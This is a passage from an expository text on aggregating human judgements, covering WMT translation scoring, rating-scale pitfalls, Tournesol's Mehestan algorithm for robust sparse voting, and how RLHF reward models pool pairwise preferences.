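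A plain average is fair if each system gets a similar mix of strict and lenient annotators. Assigning translations at random makes this likely, but a strict annotator can still see one system more often than another, as Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) point out in *Pearmut*, a description of the annotation software for the 2026 contest.

On the control tasks, the average correlation between annotators ranged from 0.17 for translations into Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. These correlations measure how far annotators agreed on which translations were better. An annotator who always gives 20 points less than a colleague still correlates with that colleague perfectly, so the figures don't reflect differences in strictness.

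Some disagreements are about how serious an error is, rather than how to use the scale. The contest asked for Serbian translations in Cyrillic, but several systems used the Latin alphabet, which Serbian is also written in. A researcher who re-examined the results found that annotators had sometimes marked every word of these translations as an error, yet the scores ranged from 10 to 90. The annotators evidently disagreed about how much the wrong alphabet mattered, and subtracting each annotator's mean would not have resolved that disagreement.

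For two language pairs, WMT had annotators mark each error's severity and type instead of giving scores, and a fixed formula added up the penalties. An error of a given kind gets the same penalty whoever marks it, but a strict annotator can still find more errors.

### Averaging coarse ratings

Researchers who evaluate other kinds of machine-written text usually ask annotators to rate each text from 1 to 5, then average the ratings. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) uses utility theory to examine what this procedure assumes. It treats a text-writing system as a lottery whose prizes are texts. If a rating measures how much an annotator values a text, the average rating estimates the expected utility of drawing a text from that system. Comparing averages shows which system the annotator prefers only if the annotator's preferences between lotteries meet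 von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

They may not. One of the conditions, which economists call independence, is that mixing the same third lottery into two others doesn't change which of the two someone prefers. Suppose a company prefers one polite chatbot to another. If both began to swear at customers occasionally, the company might find them equally unusable and stop caring which was better the rest of the time.

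Ratings from 1 to 5 show which of two texts an annotator likes more, but averaging them assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers that used such scales treated the steps as equal, and only one gave a reason. Standardising can't correct uneven steps, because it stretches the whole scale by the same factor.

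Equal steps are not enough either, because rounding can reverse a preference. Suppose an annotator values texts on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds each value up to the next whole number. Systems X and Y write two stories each:

| | Values to the annotator | Average value | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.9 and 3.9 | 3.4 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |
| Y | 2.1 and 4.1 | 3.1 | 3 and 5 | 4 |

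The annotator values X's stories more on average, but Y gets the higher average rating because rounding adds 0.1 to each of X's stories and 0.9 to each of Y's. The ratings reverse the annotator's preference whenever the extra amount that rounding adds to Y's average, compared with X's, is larger than X's true lead. Here the extra amount is 0.8 and the lead is 0.3.

Rounding up never adds as much as a full point, so a reversal is possible only when the true averages differ by less than one point. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky observe that such small differences are common, because a new system is often only slightly better than the last one. Collecting more stories with the same pattern of values would not remove the error, but using annotators with different cut-offs could, since one might rate a story worth 2.1 as a 3 and another as a 2. Lyon and Morreau's simulated panels benefited from varied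 thresholds for a similar reason. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale instead.

### Agreement on the best and worst outcomes

A continuous scale with the same limits for everyone doesn't give annotators a common unit. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe one annotator who scores everything between 0 and 10 and another who scores everything between 90 and 100. If both score every text, this difference in level cancels when the texts are compared. A difference in spread would distort the comparison more, for example if one annotator used the whole scale and the other stayed between 45 and 55.

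They add that standardising may not solve the problem, because scores may not follow a bell curve. Even a bell curve would not be enough, since an annotator's standard deviation may be small because the texts really were similar.

The computer scientist Craig Boutilier had studied a related problem in software that must make decisions for people without knowing their exact utilities. Such software can calculate an option's expected utility under each set of preferences a person might have, then average the results, weighting each by how likely that set is. Boutilier (2003) warned that the decisions depend on the scale used for each utility function. As with totals, doubling the numbers for one possible set of preferences doubles its weight. The same applies when averaging over annotators.

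Ethayarajh and Jurafsky report a condition that he proved sufficient to prevent this. It has two parts:

- Everyone agrees which outcome is best and which is worst.
- Everyone gives the best outcome the same utility, and everyone gives the worst outcome the same lower utility, which must not be negative.

This works because a person's utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero point and unit, and two points on the scale determine both. Suppose the best possible translation scores 100 and the worst scores 0. A score of 60 then means the annotator finds a translation as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of the best translation and a 40% chance of the worst. Everyone's 60 refers to the same lottery. If an annotator uses other numbers for the best and worst translations, we can convert their scores as we would with a pair of anchoring vignettes.

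These two outcomes are the same for everybody, unlike the end points in relative utilitarianism. Boutilier's condition still treats the distance from worst to best as equal for all annotators, which is reasonable when the scores estimate accuracy. But when they express enjoyment, one reader may care far more than another about getting the best text instead of the worst, and the condition counts the two readers equally.

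Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that translation can meet the condition if annotators see a correct and an incorrect translation for reference. They regard WMT's protocol from 2017 onwards as a good approximation, since it combined a continuous scale with correct references. They see no way to do this for stories. Readers who want different things from a story will disagree about which one is best, and a prompt such as "a lighthouse keeper finds a door" has no correct answer to show them.

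Translation now fits the condition less well than it did. In 2025 the human translation was in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had one, so it often wasn't the best outcome available. Kocmi and colleagues note that this may partly reflect annotators' tastes. WMT (2026) announced that many language pairs in the 2026 contest would have no human reference. In its call for a companion contest in automatic scoring, WMT (2026) said that any references would be machine translations that people had corrected or that people or software had selected.

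### The GPT-3 story experiment

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested whether these problems matter in practice using stories by GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI introduced in 2020. They used four of the models, called ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest. Ninety online workers each received five writing prompts. For each prompt, they read one story from each model and one by a human, without being told which of the five writers was human. The workers rated the stories from 1 to 5 and also compared the writers directly.

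The researchers expected five results. Three were that each model would beat the next smallest. The other two were that human writing would beat ada's and tie with davinci's. They based these two on earlier research, which had found that readers could tell human writing from GPT-2's but not from davinci's. GPT-2 is an older model not much smaller than ada.

For the direct comparisons they used their own method, system-level probabilistic assessment. It has four steps:

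1. Each annotator reads several texts from both systems, preferably written for the same prompts.
2. The annotator states, from 0 to 100, the percentage chance that system X is a better writer than system Y.
3. As an optional check, the annotator also states the chance that Y is better than X. The researchers exclude anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%.
4. The researchers average the answers and test whether the result differs significantly from 50%.

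In the results below, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Expected | Lead in average rating | Average stated chance that the first is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage and ada | babbage better | 0.644* | 68.8%* |
| curie and babbage | curie better | 0.322 | 63.0%* |
| davinci and curie | davinci better | 0.244 | 57.5%* |
| human and ada | human better | 0.822* | 58.0%* |
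| human and davinci | no difference | −0.389* | 54.4% |

Average ratings recovered two of the five expected results, and the probabilities recovered all five. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that the ratings didn't represent the annotators' real preferences.

The count overstates the contrast. The average ratings put the four models in the expected order, but two of the leads were too small to be significant. The only result in the wrong direction was davinci's lead over the human, which was significant only at the 10% level. The expectation of a tie is also doubtful, because readers who can't tell which text a human wrote may still prefer one.

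Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that the ratings didn't fail for lack of data. They calculated that their tests would almost certainly have detected differences as large as those they observed. This is hard to reconcile with the two leads that weren't statistically significant, since a test that misses significance usually has little power to detect a difference of the size observed.

Annotators gave babbage a 68.8% chance of being a better writer than ada, but gave the human only a 58.0% chance of the same. This is puzzling because they also thought curie better than babbage, davinci better than curie, and the human about as good as davinci. Leads in average rating must be consistent with one another, while stated probabilities need not be. Adding up the three leads between successive models and subtracting davinci's lead over the human gives 0.821, which matches the human's lead over ada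 except for rounding.

### What stated probabilities assume

The method avoids several assumptions behind average ratings by having each annotator weigh one text against another. For example, a system that usually writes the better story but sometimes produces nonsense would win most comparisons between single stories. But an annotator who has read several stories from each system can decide how much the nonsense matters.

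The method still assumes that annotators' stated probabilities are unbiased, meaning that errors average out to zero, and that the probabilities that X is better and that Y is better add up to 100%, with 50% standing for indifference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that probabilities are inherently comparable between annotators because they all lie between 0 and 1, although they had argued earlier that a shared scale doesn't make ratings comparable. Probabilities do have an advantage, because a 70% chance has a fixed meaning in terms of bets and a 7 for a story doesn't. But that helps only if people state their probabilities accurately, and some people say 95% where others with the same evidence would say 70%.

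A second experiment suggests that such errors occur. Annotators compared images that the picture generator DALL-E made from ordinary prompts with images it made from prompts with scrambled word order. They became more certain which system was better as they saw more examples, as expected, but people who saw only one image from each were surprisingly certain. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think these people were overconfident because they hadn't seen how much the images varied, and recommend showing at least four examples from each system.

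The averages also reflect how certain annotators are rather than how strong their preferences are. Suppose one annotator is 95% sure that system X writes better than system Y, and two others are each 60% sure that Y writes better. The average chance for X is (95 + 40 + 40)/3, or about 58%, so X wins even though most of the annotators favor Y. The first annotator has more influence because they are more certain, even if they think the difference is trivial. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their method doesn't show how large a preference is, which a company would want to know before paying for a slightly better system.

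### Scoring translations side by side

An annotator can compare several translations side by side and still score each of them. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive ESA*, with professional English-to-Japanese translators as annotators. The translations came from nine systems and one human translator. The annotators saw one to four translations per screen, marked the errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100 in steps of 5.

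Zouhar and colleagues give three reasons for showing translations together. An error in one translation alerts the annotator to similar errors in the others, seeing several possible translations makes it easier to judge each of them, and the annotator has to read the original only once.

| Translations per screen | Seconds per passage | Typical gap between two annotators' scores | Typical gap when one annotator scored the same translation twice |
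|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

They recommend showing three translations per screen, which took 31% less time than showing one and reduced the gap between annotators by 3 points. But individual annotators didn't repeat their own scores any more closely with three translations than with one. The human translation ranked fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three.

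The new protocol also describes what each part of the scale means. For instance, a translation that scores 85 to 100 needs little or no proofreading, while one that scores 20 or less is unusable unless the text is retranslated. In a smaller test with one translation per screen, this and other changes to the instructions reduced the typical gap between annotators from 15.9 points to 13.4. These descriptions partly serve the same purpose as Boutilier's fixed outcomes, without requiring a perfect translation to show people.

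WMT adopted side-by-side scoring in 2026. *In the Blind* (2026) analyses the published annotations, which include 102,060 scored items from 383 annotators and cover 48 systems.

The organisers also planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones. In 2025 they had used automatic scores to decide which systems people would judge, and those scores proved misleading. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except one, but it did considerably worse with human annotators, possibly because its developers had trained it to do well on similar automatic measures.

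Having people judge every system equally often would be expensive, so WMT planned to spend more of the annotators' time on the strongest ones. This means that systems get scores on different passages, some of them harder than others. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, propose a correction that resembles the simplest model of strict and lenient reviewers:

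score of system *m* on passage *x* = quality of *m* + difficulty of *x* + random error

The method uses the available scores to estimate each system's quality and each passage's difficulty, with lower values for harder passages. It then fills in the missing scores and compares the systems as if people had judged them all on every passage. The model assumes that a hard passage lowers every system's score by the same amount, and it has no term for the annotator's strictness. Standardising would be particularly risky in such a contest, because annotators who joined late would see mostly good translations, and subtracting each annotator's mean score would penalise the best systems.

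When translations are scored side by side, each one's score depends partly on its rivals, which WMT had hoped to avoid by giving up rankings. In the Japanese test, a translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the same screen. Choosing the translations on each screen at random spreads this effect fairly evenly, and *Contrastive ESA* treats it as negligible. But with three translations per screen, the two best systems were only 0.6 points apart. Rounding to the nearest 5 could also reverse a lead that small, though it can do much less harm than rounding to one of five ratings.

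## Tournesol: combining sparse scores from volunteers

WMT's organisers can decide which translations each annotator scores. Tournesol, a website that recommends YouTube videos, can't assign videos to its raters, because they are volunteers who judge videos they have chosen to watch. Anyone can open an account, including people who want to promote or suppress a video.

Lê Nguyên Hoang, a researcher and science YouTuber, co-founded Tournesol because he was worried about recommendation algorithms and troll campaigns, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*. *Tournesol* (2021), the paper that introduced the site, describes the goal as a large, secure and trustworthy database of human judgements.

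Volunteers compare two videos and say which one Tournesol should recommend more often, rather than scoring each video themselves. Tournesol then uses a generalised Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, to find the scores that best fit each volunteer's answers. Comparisons show only the differences between videos, so each volunteer's zero point is arbitrary. Volunteers who give emphatic answers also get more widely spread scores than cautious ones. Tournesol therefore has to put everyone's scores on a common scale before combining them.

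Tournesol's browser extension prompts people to compare videos they have just watched. The Firefox listing shows 1,707 users, and ChromeBoard's *Tournesol Extension*, a third-party listing, shows more than 4,000 on Chrome for a version from February 2026. Not all of them contribute comparisons, and some contributors may not use the extension. But a few thousand people can cover only a tiny part of YouTube, and two of them may not have compared any of the same videos.

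### Why each volunteer's own scores are not enough

In *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022), Allouah, Guerraoui, Hoang and a colleague develop a method for this situation called Mehestan. They first prove that stretching or standardising each rater's scores separately can't solve the problem, even if all the raters agree.

Suppose video 1 has quality 1, video 2 has quality 2, and so on. Each volunteer scores videos 1 and 2 and one other. Stretching a volunteer's scores to run from 0 to 1 gives video 1 a 0 and the other video a 1, whether its quality is 3 or 300, so all the videos from number 3 upwards tie. Standardising has nearly the same effect. Allouah and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on how the normalised scores are combined, any normalisation that uses only the rater's own scores fails in this way. As the number of videos grows, the correlation between the final scores and quality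 falls to nearly zero.

The volunteers' scores for videos 1 and 2 contain the missing information. A volunteer who also saw video 300 finds the difference between them tiny compared with the rest of the range, while one who also saw video 3 finds it large. Mehestan uses such differences to adjust each volunteer's scale to match everyone else's.

### How Mehestan finds a common scale

Suppose two raters, S and T, have scored five videos between them. They share V, W and X.

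| | Z | V | W | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| T | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | |

S and T both use the whole range from 0 to 10, but T puts the videos they both rated twice as far apart as S does. If they see the same differences in quality, one point on S's scale equals two on T's.

**Step 1.** Mehestan rescales each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1, as relative utilitarianism does. In this example, that only means dividing every score by 10. Let *x*ₙ(*a*) be rater *n*'s rescaled score for video *a*.

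**Step 2.** Each rater *m* then suggests a stretch for rater *n*:

*s*ₙₘ = average of |*x*ₘ(*a*) − *x*ₘ(*b*)| / |*x*ₙ(*a*) − *x*ₙ(*b*)|

The average covers every pair of videos *a* and *b* that both raters scored, as long as each rater gave the two videos different scores. T's gaps are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, and S's are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, so comparing the two raters gives a stretch of 2 for S and 0.5 for T. Comparing each rater with themselves gives 1. Averaging each rater's two values gives *s* = 1.5 for S and 0.75 for T.

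**Step 3.** The raters suggest shifts in the same way, using all the videos they share:

*t*ₙₘ = average of *s*ₘ*x*ₘ(*a*) − *s*ₙ*x*ₙ(*a*)

After stretching, S's scores for V, W and X are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and T's are 0.15, 0.45 and 0.75. T's scores are all 0.15 higher, so T suggests that S move up by 0.15, and S suggests that T move down by the same amount. Each also suggests no shift for themselves, so the average suggested shifts are +0.075 for S and −0.075 for T.

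**Step 4.** Each rater's final scores are *s*ₙ*x*ₙ(*a*) + *t*ₙ, and Mehestan combines them video by video, using a modified median.

| Rescaled scores | Z | V | W | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.675 | 1.575 |
| T | −0.075 | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.675 | |

The two raters now agree exactly on the videos they both rated, and Y is 0.9 above X. If we had averaged the scores from the first step, Y would have been only 0.3 above X, because T had never seen Y and gave X the highest score.

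Like the calibration methods for conference reviewers, this method relies on items that two raters have in common. But those methods assume that reviewers are honest, and here, taking averages in steps 2 and 3 would let dishonest volunteers skew the results.

### Limiting what one account can do

Suppose M wants to promote video U. M gives videos V, W and X scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and gives U a 10. After each rater's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, S's scores for V, W and X are 200 times as far apart as M's, and T's are 400 times as far apart. Comparing M with S and T therefore gives stretch factors of 200 and 400 for M. Averaging these with M's own factor of 1 gives about 200, so U ends up with a score of about 200 while every other video stays below 2.

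M can also interfere with other people's scales. M's gaps between the shared videos are so small that M suggests a stretch close to 0 for S and T, which shrinks their scores. Allouah and colleagues point out that this vulnerability comes from letting raters influence one another's scales.

An ordinary median would not protect U, because M is the only person who has scored it. Calicarpa, a company where Hoang works, makes this point in slides about Tournesol, which note that most items on the web never get any reviews. Even with many raters a median can jump. If 100 raters give a video a 0 and 100 give it a 1, one more rater can move the median from one end to the other. (When any number between the two would be a median, Allouah and colleagues choose the one closest to 0.)

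Mehestan replaces the median with the number *z* that minimises

*z*² / (2ℓ) + |*z* − *y*₁| + |*z* − *y*₂| + …

where the *y*'s are the raters' rescaled scores for the video. Without the first term, this would be the ordinary median. We can picture each rater pulling the result towards their own score with a force of 1, however far away it is, while a spring pulls it towards 0 with a force of *z*/ℓ. The slides call this "one person, one unit force". A single rater can stretch the spring only as far as ℓ, and *k* raters can stretch it only as far as *k*ℓ. With 200 raters split evenly between 0 and 1, an extra rater moves the result by at most ℓ instead of by 1.

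For the suggested stretches and shifts, Mehestan needs something closer to an average. It centres an interval on this modified median, moves any suggestion outside the interval to the nearest edge, and then averages. The interval widens as the number of raters grows, but each rater's share of the average shrinks at the same rate, so one rater's influence stays limited. In a large enough group, the interval covers every sincere suggestion and the result is the ordinary average.

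Allouah and colleagues prove that removing any one rater changes each video's final score by at most *L*, a limit the operator chooses, whatever scores the rater gives and however many videos the rater scores. They call this Lipschitz resilience. To achieve it, Mehestan sets ℓ to *L*/7 and also uses *L*/7 when it averages suggestions. A rater can then shift a score by at most *L*/7 through the stretches, 5*L*/7 through the shifts and *L*/7 through the final median, for a total of *L*. If *L* is 0.1, M can raise U to only about 0.014.

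Reference items, such as anchoring vignettes, would not usually provide this protection if an algorithm chose them from the raters' scores, because one rater could change which items it selected and suddenly change everyone's scale.

The limit applies to each account, so 100 fake accounts can move a score by up to 100*L*. Tournesol therefore must decide how much weight each account gets. *Tournesol* (2022), a later description of the platform, describes voting rights that depend on the owner's email domain and on trust that spreads from one contributor to another. An account with half a voting right can move a score by at most *L*/2.

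### When unanimous opinions survive

A method that gave every video a 0 would also limit each rater's influence. The second guarantee, sparse unanimity, rules this out. It says that Mehestan recovers the raters' shared opinion, except for its zero point and unit, under three conditions:

- There is one list of true scores, and each rater's scores are a rescaling of the part of it that they have seen.
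- Every two raters are comparable. This means that there are two videos that both of them have scored and that neither of them scored equally.
- Every video has enough raters.

Scores here can be compared even if a point means different things to different raters, as long as there is enough overlap to work out how one rater's points correspond to another's. This assumes that the raters agree about the videos.

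The second condition is demanding because it applies to every pair of raters. Tan and colleagues showed that a chain of shared papers can link two reviewers who have none in common, as long as the scores contain no random errors. Mehestan's guarantee doesn't cover raters linked only by such a chain. On a site where volunteers choose among millions of videos, many pairs will fail the condition. The method still produces scores, but a rater who isn't comparable with anyone else keeps a stretch of 1 from the first step, so the best video they have seen still counts as much as the best video anyone else has seen.

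Allouah and colleagues show that it is enough for each video to have

(8/*L*) × (largest gap in true scores / smallest gap in true scores)²

raters, leaving out gaps of zero. In the example, the true scores could be 0, 1, 3, 5 and 11 for Z, V, W, X and Y. The largest gap is 11 times the smallest, so with *L* = 0.1 the formula asks for 9,680 raters per video. Tournesol's extension has only a few thousand users. The formula covers the worst case, however, and this example needs far fewer. If the group consists of equal numbers of copies of S and T, 140 of each are enough.

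They also guarantee that under these conditions the final scores of at least two videos differ by 1 point or more. Without this guarantee, a method could meet any limit on a rater's influence by dividing all the final scores by a large number.

Neither guarantee covers cases where sincere raters disagree. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method that limits each rater's influence can always recover an opinion shared by a majority but not by everyone. In the example of P, Q and R, Mehestan leaves the stretched scores unchanged because all three raters have gaps of the same sizes. With no limit on influence, the medians are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C, so B wins. Mehestan can't determine whether P cares more about the result than Q and R do.

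Like relative utilitarianism, Tournesol's method can't satisfy Arrow's independence condition. Scoring a new video can change a volunteer's scale, which can change the order of two other videos. Allouah and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Experiments with simulated raters

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated honest raters and 300 items. They drew the items' true scores from a bell curve and gave each rater a random stretch and shift. Each rater scored a random selection of items, except that half of them never scored the top 20% and the other half never scored the bottom 20%. This imitates volunteers who seek out different kinds of material. The experiment compared four methods by how closely their results correlated with the true scores, averaged over 20 runs:

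| | Few items per rater | More items per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Plain median | failed | failed |
| Median of scores stretched from 0 to 1 | better than Mehestan | did not recover the true scores |
| Mehestan, no limit on influence | too little overlap | recovered the true scores |
| Mehestan, *L* = 0.1 | too little overlap | slightly worse than without a limit |

The first column shows how much the method depends on overlap between raters. If each rater has a 10% chance of scoring any given item, two raters share about two items on average. At 2%, only about one pair in twelve shares any item, and one shared item is not enough to compare how much they stretch the scale.

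In the test with malicious raters, each honest rater scored about 8% of the items, so an item got about 12 honest scores. The malicious raters all submitted the same random scores and covered every item, so 13 of them were enough to outnumber the honest scores on a typical item. The plain median failed in this test too. Mehestan did poorly without a limit, because the malicious raters could distort the honest raters' scales, but it did better with *L* = 0.1. Stretching alone doesn't have this weakness, since it adjusts each rater's scores using only that rater's own scores.

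Mehestan's advantage over stretching alone was larger when a few true scores were extreme. An extreme item compresses all the other scores of any rater who has seen it, and Mehestan can undo this by comparing that rater with others. It also did better when each rater could score only items from the top 60% or only items from the bottom 60%.

These conditions are favourable because the honest raters agreed perfectly and made no errors. The experiments show that the method can recover a common opinion from incomplete scores, but not how much of the disagreement between real volunteers comes from their use of the scale. Calibration worked much better on simulated conference reviewers than on real student markers, and this method could also work much better in simulation than on real volunteers.

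### What Tournesol uses now

The platform has never relied on Mehestan alone. The 2022 version assigned voting rights, turned comparisons into individual scores, put these on a common scale with an adaptation of Mehestan, and processed and combined the results. Tournesol's current software documentation describes a default procedure from a later paper, *Solidago: A Modular Pipeline for Collaborative Scaling*. This procedure computes a trust score for each user, partly from other users who vouch for them, and gives each user a separate voting right for each video. The guarantees for the original Mehestan algorithm therefore don't automatically apply to the scores on the site.

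Allouah and colleagues also suggest an extension for uncertain scores, which is useful when a volunteer has compared a video only once or twice. A rater has less than full influence while the combined score lies within their margin of uncertainty, and almost full influence when it lies far outside. Each rater's influence is still limited.

### Sincere opinions that look like manipulation

M could be sincere. Someone who finds V, W and X almost equally dull and thinks U is wonderful would submit the same scores. If everyone else would agree after watching U, a score of 200 would be correct. But Mehestan can't infer this from one person's scores, so it limits a sincere enthusiast's influence as much as a manipulator's.

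The effect can be large for videos with few raters. Suppose 20 people have scored Y, and their rescaled scores are all 1.575, as S's was. With *L* = 0.1, they can raise Y to only 20 × 0.1/7, or about 0.29. If hundreds of people have scored W, it keeps its 0.375 and ranks above Y, even though all 20 people who scored Y think Y is far better. Y would need 111 such raters to reach its full score.

The spring's resting point makes this worse for good videos. In the example, 0 lies halfway between S's lowest score and T's, so a video with little support starts near the bottom of the list. That is a sensible precaution for a site that recommends videos, since an unknown video does little harm if nobody sees it. But volunteers who discover an excellent video have to persuade many others to rate it before it can rise.

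Raising *L* would let small groups count for more, but would also give each manipulator more influence. Lowering it has the opposite effect. The formula for the number of raters contains 1/*L*, so halving the limit doubles the number the guarantee requires. Allouah and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid this trade-off.

More raters would relax it for popular videos, but even then the final median doesn't reflect how strongly people disagree with the result. A volunteer who thinks a video's score is slightly too high lowers it as much as one who thinks the video is dangerous. This removes most of the reward for exaggerating that range voting suffers from, but it also means a volunteer with a good reason for an extreme score can't make it count for more.

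## Human feedback for language models: scores or comparisons

Tournesol turns each volunteer's comparisons into that volunteer's own scores, then looks for a common scale. Companies that train language models also ask people to compare outputs, but they usually pool everyone's choices and fit one set of scores. This seems to avoid the question of how one rater's points correspond to another's.

### How judgements train a reward model

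The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe its steps:

1. Raters judge outputs that a language model has written for the same prompt. In the basic version they see two and choose the better one. Other versions ask them to rank or score several.
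2. Developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict these judgements. It gives any output a number, the output's reward.
3. They adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher rewards.

For choices, the second step normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Tournesol uses in a generalised form. If output X has a reward *g* higher than output Y, the chance that a rater chooses X is

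1 / (1 + exp(−*g*))

This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when *g* is 1 and 95% when *g* is 3. Training finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), applies the same formula directly to the language model, without a separate reward model.

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out that collecting human feedback is very different from holding an election. Voters judge a fixed list of candidates, whereas each rater sees only a few of an unlimited number of possible outputs. There is also no guarantee about which raters see which outputs, and the reward model must score outputs that no one has judged.

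### What people do with a slider

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, built a large public dataset of scores that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to 21 language models. Participants talked with the models about subjects they chose, many of them controversial, and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that earlier numbers would not influence later ones.

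Kirk and colleagues chose scores partly because they show how strongly someone prefers a response and can be turned into rankings, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that using a slider takes more thought, which adds noise, and that scores are less comparable between people than rankings are.

They ranked the 21 models by turning the ratings into wins and losses between pairs, counting ratings within 5 points of each other as ties. This only partly solves the problem, because someone who keeps every rating between 60 and 70 will produce many more ties than someone who uses the whole slider. They measured how well each model would serve a population by averaging its ratings, which requires a common unit, and separately by counting how often people rated it highest.

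Standardising each participant's ratings would be risky here, as it was at WMT, because participants rated different material. They wrote their own prompts, and after the first turn they saw responses only from the model they had just rated highest. Someone who had long conversations therefore rated mostly responses from models they preferred.

Two years later, 530 of the participants returned for a second experiment, reported in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026). Each talked with four models side by side, then ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100. The same person's ranking and ratings, given in the same session, agreed on the best model in only 68.8% of trials.

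The ratings did show a difference that the rankings didn't. One of the four models had learned from everyone's pooled ratings in the first study, and another had also learned each participant's own preferences. The personalised model had a statistically significant lead of 1.46 points in the ratings, but it didn't rank first significantly more often. The analysis gave each participant a separate baseline, which adjusts for some people giving higher ratings overall but not for some using a wider range of the scale.

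### What a choice leaves out

A choice between two outputs has no zero point or scale units for raters to interpret differently. In the example of raters P, Q and R, Q chooses B over A whether the scores of 8 and 6 came from caring little about the difference or from being reserved in using the scale. Choosing is also easier than marking a slider. Comparisons therefore avoid both of the PRISM team's objections to scores.

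Comparisons don't record how strong a preference is, so P's preference for A by 10 points and Q's preference for B by 2 points each become one choice. Developers often collect this information and then discard it. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) discusses five well-known RLHF projects that asked raters which output was better and by how much. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, used an eight-point scale in 2022. According to the paper, such projects typically reduce the answers to wins, losses and perhaps ties before training the reward model.

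A choice also doesn't show whether the losing output was any good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three responses, judged by three people. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard a response that most of the judges accepted. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would give two or more of them majority support on about 80% of prompts. The study still illustrates that a losing response can be acceptable.

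### The Borda count inside a reward model

Pooling raters' choices would be harmless if the raters agreed apart from random errors. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues examine what happens when raters want different things. Building on earlier work by Anand Siththaranjan and others, they show that with enough data, training on pooled choices ranks outputs by their win rate, the chance that a random rater prefers an output to a random alternative. If every alternative comes up equally often, this gives the same order as the Borda count.

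The qualification about alternatives matters. In the earlier example, P scores outputs A, B, C and D as 10, 0, 5 and 5, while Q and R both score them as 6, 8, 7 and 0. If raters always choose the output they score higher and toss a coin when the scores are equal, A wins a third of the time against B and against C, but every time against D. B wins two thirds of the time against each of the others. The developers draw both outputs in each pair at random, and an output paired with itself gets half a win.

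| Win rate | All four drawn equally often | D drawn 70% of the time, the others 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 54.2% | 81.7% |
| B | 62.5% | 65.0% |
| C | 58.3% | 73.3% |
| D | 25.0% | 40.0% |

B comes first in one column and third in the other, although the raters' preferences are the same in both. A overtakes B once D makes up more than 40% of the outputs drawn, because everyone prefers A to D, but P doesn't prefer B to D. Collecting more choices in the same proportions would give the same result. Ranked by average score, A would come first and B third however often each output was drawn.

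This can happen without anyone deliberately favouring D. The second column also fits a case where ten outputs are drawn equally often and seven of them are slightly different versions of D. Conitzer and colleagues warn that chatbot responses may often be near-copies of one another, and that the Borda count handles such copies badly.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often sampling matters with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated from the answers how much different political groups valued each option, then calculated win rates for different mixtures of alternatives. Changing the mixture could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. For half of these 306 questions, shifting less than a quarter of the sampling from some options to others was enough to change the ranking.

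They also show that pooled choices can favour an output that nobody likes much. Suppose three equally large groups value summaries like this:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1.33** | **1** | **1.33** |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the medium summary is chosen over each of the other two 50.3% of the time, so it ranks first. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. Their criticism assumes that the groups' numbers share a unit. If the third group's 1 stood for as much satisfaction as the first group's 4, the medium summary would also be best on average.

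### Why the average cannot be recovered

Shirali and colleagues prove that if the choices are anonymous, no method can recover the average reward of each option from pooled choices, or even how the options rank by average reward.

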